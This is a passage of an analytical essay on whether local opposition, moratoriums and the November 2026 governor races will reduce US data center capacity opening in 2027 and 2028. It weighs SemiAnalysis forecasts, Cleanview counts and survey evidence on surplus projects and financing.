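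*Rechenzentren unerwünscht* (2026), a German article, reports that Microsoft decided not to extend a contract with the British cloud company Nscale. It also says Meta has warned of hurdles to building in the United States. Customers decline to extend contracts for many reasons, including price, so Microsoft's decision isn't good evidence of deterrence without a statement from the company.

Holtec makes small nuclear reactors and depends on data centers as customers, but it does not build data centers itself. Kommersant also reports that SB Energy, which is building a data center for OpenAI in Ohio, postponed its own listing after bankers found too few buyers. Local opposition may have worried investors, but SB Energy had also lost $3.2 billion in half a year and had not yet opened a data center.

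In August, Morgan Stanley was already telling clients that "capital alone no longer clears a site", in the words of a Fortune headline (2026). *After Playing the Villain in the Midterms, Data Center Operators Regroup* (Clark, 2026) reports a September survey by Salute, a data center services company, in which 84 percent of operators said they had felt the effects of community opposition. An operator could truthfully say that even if the only effect was one unpleasant meeting, so we can't tell from the survey how many changed their plans.

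Opposition could also deter projects by making them harder to finance. Interconnected points out that Meta, Google, Amazon and Oracle had issued almost $200 billion in bonds by August 2026, up from a little over $100 billion in all of 2025. A company that borrows to build a data center can't earn the money back until the data center opens, and lenders may want higher interest if they think a local vote could delay the opening. The argument is plausible, but it applies less to moratoriums than to problems late in a project, such as a missing pipeline, because a moratorium usually stops a project before the developer has borrowed most of the money.

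### Why the loss would appear in 2028 or later

A project that opponents stop at the zoning stage in 2026 would almost never have opened in 2027. The table gives rough dates for projects stopped in mid-2026, based on the construction times above and Knuhtsen and colleagues' estimate that it can take more than four years to get from land purchase to delivery.

| Step that opponents stop | Work still to come | Likely opening without the opposition |
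|---|---|---|
| Last building permit | 12 to 18 months of construction | Second half of 2027 |
| Rezoning | Site plan, state permits and construction | 2028 or later |
| Land purchase | The whole project | 2030 or later |

Deterrence mostly happens at the last two steps, so the forecast for 2027 could be steady whether local bans deter many projects or none. The Insider, citing the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield, reports that capacity under construction rose 48 percent between December 2025 and June 2026. That rise is also compatible with either case, because developers had chosen most of those sites before the summer's surge in moratoriums.

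SemiAnalysis accepts the point about timing. In their pre-election article, Barkin and colleagues described 2027 as largely locked in and wrote that "the fight is over 2028". They expect 62.2 gigawatts that year, including 43.5 in 13 states, 10 of which elected governors in November. They calculated that if candidates who favored a pause won every race they were in, the states they won would have about 30 gigawatts due in 2028. If the less restrictive candidate won every race, the total in states with a governor who favored a pause would fall to 5.7 gigawatts, mainly in Ohio and Oregon, where both candidates supported one.

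The result was closer to the first case. Hinojosa won in Texas, which accounts for nearly 30 percent of the 2028 additions, or about 18 gigawatts. With the 5.7 gigawatts that were exposed regardless of who won, the total is roughly 24 gigawatts, not counting other states where a candidate who favored a pause won.

The audit showed that projects exposed to a pause are not always delayed. If the new pauses held up 7.5 percent of this capacity, the rate the audit found for local moratoriums, the loss in 2028 would be less than 2 gigawatts. At 40 percent, the lowest rate consistent with the audit's rounded figures for New York, the loss would be almost 10 gigawatts. The second rate is probably the better guide for a statewide pause, but it comes from only one state, and a new governor may settle for conditions that developers can meet.

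Brad Gerstner, the investor who had doubted SemiAnalysis' forecast, said on election night that 25 to 35 percent of the 2027 buildout could be at risk. That seems too high. Only about a quarter of the capacity due that year in the top 20 states had not started construction, so even the bottom of his range would put nearly all of that unstarted capacity at risk. His estimate would be easier to defend for 2028.

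The first useful test will come well before the end of 2028, because a data center that takes a year to build must be started by late 2027 to be finished by then. If between half and all of the 62.2 gigawatts has yet to start, developers need to begin roughly 8 to 16 gigawatts in each of four quarters. The quarterly record in Cleanview's count is 11.7 gigawatts. Several quarters near 8 gigawatts would suggest a shortfall in 2028, though a shortage of turbines could cause one just as easily as a shortage of counties willing to host data centers.

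### Whether surplus projects can replace the losses

SemiAnalysis has a good reply to worries about deterrence: developers propose far more data centers than anyone can build. Knuhtsen and colleagues call early-stage projects "structurally oversupplied". In their view, opposition often stops a speculative rezoning but seldom slows a project that has money and equipment. When a county rejects one proposal, a customer can rent space in another project.

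The numbers seem to support this. Developers have planned 416.7 gigawatts of data center capacity in the United States, more than six times the 64.8 gigawatts in operation, according to Cleanview figures in The National's *Rage against the machines* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects about 100 gigawatts to open in 2027 and 2028 combined, about a quarter of the planned total. If cancellations continued at the early 2026 rate of 3.5 gigawatts a quarter, developers would lose 14 gigawatts a year, a little over 3 percent of the planned total.

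But a project that nobody was going to build can't replace a real one. SemiAnalysis classed 311 of the 410 gigawatts in the Texas queue as phantom demand, which leaves about 24 percent as real. If the same share of Cleanview's 416.7 gigawatts were real, that would be about 100 gigawatts, almost exactly what SemiAnalysis expects to open in the two years, so there would be almost no surplus. The true surplus is probably larger, because a list of planned projects should contain fewer duplicates than a grid queue. Still, SemiAnalysis can't dismiss the cancellations as phantom projects and also count phantom projects as replacements for the serious ones that were canceled.

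Growth in requests for large grid connections doesn't settle whether local bans have deterred projects. Nationwide, these requests rose from more than half a terawatt in December 2025 to over a terawatt by June 2026. Local opposition could add to the total, because a developer worried about moratoriums has good reason to request power at three sites instead of one.

The spare projects also have to be in places that continue to allow data centers. After the election, Goldman Sachs estimated that the states where Democrats were likely to add restrictions on data centers held about 45 percent of planned US capacity, with about 25 percent in Texas alone, according to Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums* (2026). Surplus sites in Texas can make up for a campus blocked by an Ohio township, but not for a freeze across Texas.

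Land with power already seems scarce. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that companies such as Lancium and Cloverleaf are doing remarkably well by selling or leasing land in crowded markets that has a grid connection or is due to get one. Buyers wouldn't pay extra for that land if they could easily find a suitable replacement. Most of the surplus proposals lack power, so a moratorium that removes one of the few sites with power could slow the buildout more than one would expect from the national totals.

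On-site generation may ease the shortage by making remote land usable. The Economist reported in June that over a third of data centers were expected to generate all their own power by 2030. A developer who doesn't need the grid can choose from many more counties, so any one county's moratorium is easier to avoid. But a state freeze on air permits, like the one in Texas, can block this option too.
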